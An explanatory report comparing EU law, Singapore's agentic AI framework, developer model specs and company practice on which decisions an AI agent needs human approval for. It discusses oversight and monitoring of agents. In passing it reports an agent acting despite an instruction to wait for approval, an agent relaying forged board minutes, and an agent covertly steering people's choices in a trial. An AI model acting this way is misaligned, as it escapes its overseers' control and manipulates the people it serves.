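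### Emergency triage under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems for emergency patient triage among these, but not tools for sorting a private inbox, writing code or buying supplies.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

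These articles don't require a nurse to approve every rating. Article 14 does normally require two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore probably comply with Article 14 while letting an agent lower a patient's urgency, if a trained nurse monitored the queue and could reverse the change. A general chatbot that advises someone at home to wait may not be covered, because the classification depends on the provider's stated purpose.

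The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Triage software can belong to both groups, and the amended article on dates doesn't specify which date applies in that case.

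Many systems will also be exempt after those dates. If a company sells the first copy of a triage system before the relevant date, it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy an exempt system in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

For the other three decisions, the AI Act's main relevant duty concerns staff training. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their employees' understanding of it, but under the 2026 changes they need not guarantee any particular level. An employer could comply even if the person who approves an agent's orders understands little about how the agent fails.

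### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Moving a patient down an emergency queue could well qualify.

The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use health data have stricter conditions. They normally require either explicit consent, which someone with chest pain is poorly placed to give freely, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

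A decision can count as "solely" automated even when a person is involved. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A hospital whose nurses confirm nearly every suggested rating without looking could therefore be making solely automated decisions.

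The 2026 changes to the AI Act leave the GDPR almost unchanged. One exception lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. That could help a hospital compare how often its agent underrates patients from different groups, although the rule doesn't require this.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore has the most specific list of actions that need approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, introduced the first version in January. The current one, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an official regulator, but is guidance and not law. It recommends a person's approval for four kinds of action:

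- high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in health care or anything that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as using a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

IMDA suggests refusing an agent's action by default if no approval policy covers it or the person who should approve it can't be reached. For OpenClaw, it advises enforcing approvals through software where possible, because an agent may "forget" a rule in its prompt. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval was a rule of that kind.

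The framework also describes how companies apply these ideas. Dayos, which automates office software, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

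Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but a reset is reversible only if the request is genuine. An impostor who obtains a new password can copy confidential files before anyone notices, and changing the password again won't undo the copying. Dayos audits a sample of these actions biweekly, which may be too late to prevent the theft. A company that classifies actions by reversibility should therefore also ask who might gain by triggering them.

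### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of how their models should behave, including when a user's instructions don't settle a question. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told a model working independently to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which could cover acceptable costs and when to pause for approval. It treated spending money, deleting files and contacting other people as side effects that the model should limit and, if possible, make reversible, for example by backing up a folder before deleting files. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, reasoning that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

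Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, so it encourages Claude to find ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It also encourages Claude to be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. If another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. This rule could have helped in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where one shop agent passed forged board minutes to another.

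These documents cover far more situations than the laws do, but they influence a model mainly through training, and no software outside the model enforces them.

### Four decisions compared

| Decision | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Singapore's framework | Developers' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 200 emails | No specific rule | Usually no rule | Approval if deletion is permanent | Pause if it is hard to undo |
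| Add an unknown package | No specific rule | No rule | Not listed | Depends on the agreed scope |
| Place a $9,000 order | No specific rule | Usually no rule | Approval | Stay within agreed costs |
| Lower a patient's urgency | Trained overseer, from December 2027 at the earliest | Real human involvement, with exceptions | Approval if it counts as a final decision | Depends on the stakes and the agreed scope |

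All three public texts give a person some role in the decision about the patient, but at different times. Singapore's framework recommends approval beforehand. Article 14 requires somebody who can intervene. Where the GDPR permits an automated decision, the patient may be able to have a person reconsider it afterwards, which is little use to a patient who needs immediate treatment. None of the three distinguishes between raising and lowering a patient's urgency, although wrongly lowering it is usually more dangerous for that patient.

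Whether Singapore's rule on irreversible actions covers deleting the 200 emails depends on what "delete" means. The rule would not cover moving them to a trash folder for 30 days, because that isn't permanent, though Singapore's rule on unusual behaviour might. If the emails are job applications and deleting them amounts to rejecting the applicants, Article 22 could apply. Filtering job applications is also a high-risk use under the AI Act, but a general mail agent might fall outside that category because its provider did not intend it for recruitment.

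The $9,000 order is small enough for a US federal cardholder to place without competing quotes, but Singapore's framework would normally require approval because the order creates a liability and leads to a payment. The framework isn't entirely consistent about payments. It lists them as irreversible without giving a minimum amount, but elsewhere describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. In one of its examples, the human resources director at the company Terminal 3 sets a ceiling for the whole payroll before each monthly run, and hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. This is a sensible way to approve many payments at once, but swapping two employees' salaries would not breach a ceiling on the total.

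None of the texts specifically covers the unknown package, although its code may run as soon as the agent installs it. Tencent's coding agent, another example in Singapore's framework, asks for approval before running a shell command, but a developer can make that approval permanent for a project or command. If a developer did this for the install command, the agent might install later packages without asking, unless its monitoring found them suspicious.

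### What a written grant of authority contains

A company can fill such gaps with its own policy. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose an Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that sets out an agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with others, monitoring and rules for later changes. They illustrate it with an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital and one that reviews code:

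| Part of the policy | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the chart, compare medication lists, look up appointments | Read the changes, run automated checks |
| May only propose | Discharge instructions for a clinician | Comments for a developer |
| May never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders | Merge changes, modify protected branches, alter the release process |
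| Must stop if | Missing chart data is unresolved after two hours, a system is unavailable or a clinician overrides it | The review ends or the developer dismisses every suggestion |
| May remember afterwards | Anonymised patterns, with authorisation | Anonymised code patterns |
| After a model upgrade | Retest every limit and escalation rule, with clinical sign-off | Retest accuracy and limits on a 30-day sample |

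The last three rows cover things few people would think to include in a prompt. Without a stopping rule, an agent that can't find a patient's medication list may keep searching, or continue without it. The upgrade rule matters because a new model may interpret the same limit differently.

Before writing a policy, a team has to justify using an agent. Arora and colleagues set six tests for this, including whether the steps are too unpredictable to specify in advance and whether an agent would be measurably better than a simpler system. Their example code reviewer fails four of the six, so they recommend a simpler system and complete the reviewer's policy only as an illustration.

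The discharge agent passes on the condition that it reduces discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. This is a weak test, and a hospital would need a much larger sample. If 30% of discharges are currently delayed (27 in 90), an agent with no effect on delays would still meet that part of the target by luck about one time in ten, and an agent that cut delays by 20% would miss it about half the time.

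The example policy also has gaps. It requires the agent to escalate a conflict to a clinician after "N attempts" but does not specify N. It has no rule on which patient's discharge to prepare first, although that decision affects who goes home today and how soon a bed becomes free. Refusing unlisted actions by default would expose such gaps but would cause frequent interruptions at first.

Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not tested the policy on a working system. They describe turning such policies into software controls as an open problem. A rule such as "may never sign discharge orders" is only an instruction until someone builds a control to enforce it. This one is easy to enforce, because the hospital can give the agent a login without permission to sign them.

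### Decisions reserved inside AI companies

Outsiders often can't tell which decisions an organisation reserves for people, even at the companies that build the agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) examines how those companies delegate their own research to agents. By Anthropic's measure, Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Anthropic is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions", but has not named the decisions.

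Published figures on review also don't show which actions an agent can't take without a person's approval. People at Anthropic read about 50 records of agent sessions a week, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most one in a million of those on its most-used internal platform. That may be enough review if the automated monitors choose the right 50.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to tell the government which decisions they reserve for people and how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals, and to report each time an agent makes a reserved decision anyway. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such companies and could gain from a requirement for outside checks. Still, companies could disclose their list of reserved decisions with very little effort, and a hospital or a bank could publish a similar list for its own agents.

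### Signatures without scrutiny

A common objection to all these rules is that people can approve decisions without really scrutinizing them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Pistillo and colleagues cite another trial in which 86% of the time people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway. Requiring approval may even do harm if it leads a company to drop a more effective automatic check.

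To measure how carefully people review an agent's proposals, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change them and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals are a warning sign of careless review. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Code's permission prompts, because it may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

Planting known mistakes, as Anthropic's vendor did, resolves this ambiguity. The US Transportation Security Administration already projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they notice. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday performance. A hospital would have to use invented patients so that a missed test case could not delay anyone's care.

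Another reply is that a signature has some value even if the reviewer catches few mistakes. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned responsibility. This is a good argument for naming a person who answers for an agent's work, but a much weaker one for asking that person to sign every action, because Dykstra also notes that agents produce more work than meetings, sign-offs and audits can handle. A nurse with ten seconds per patient can be blamed for a wrong rating without having had a fair chance to prevent it.

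IMDA's recommendations address part of this problem. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, and says reviewers of high-risk actions can be asked to write down their reasons before deciding. Because writing reasons takes time, this helps only if requests are rare. IMDA also suggests showing reviewers the agent's confidence, but this could mislead them, since ChatGPT Health's confidence was almost as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

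### What users want to keep

Users' own wishes match these rules only partly. For Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 American adults rated how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated one task from each of nine areas. These are some of the results:

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
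|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | – | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | – | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should work. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. But participants explicitly reserved a review or the final decision for a person in only 8.8% of the descriptions. Participants were not asked directly about control, so others may have wanted it without mentioning it.

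The participants were describing imagined agents, and 62% had a positive view of AI. The general public might want to delegate less, as might people who have recently lost emails because of a real agent.

Preferences are also a poor guide to protecting other people. Participants rated how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about, but these ratings had no measurable effect on how much of the task they wanted to automate. Communication was the area where the largest share wanted AI to do everything, yet Singapore's framework recommends human approval for actions such as sending messages. Much of the harm from a wrong or indiscreet message may fall on the recipient, while the time saved goes to the user.
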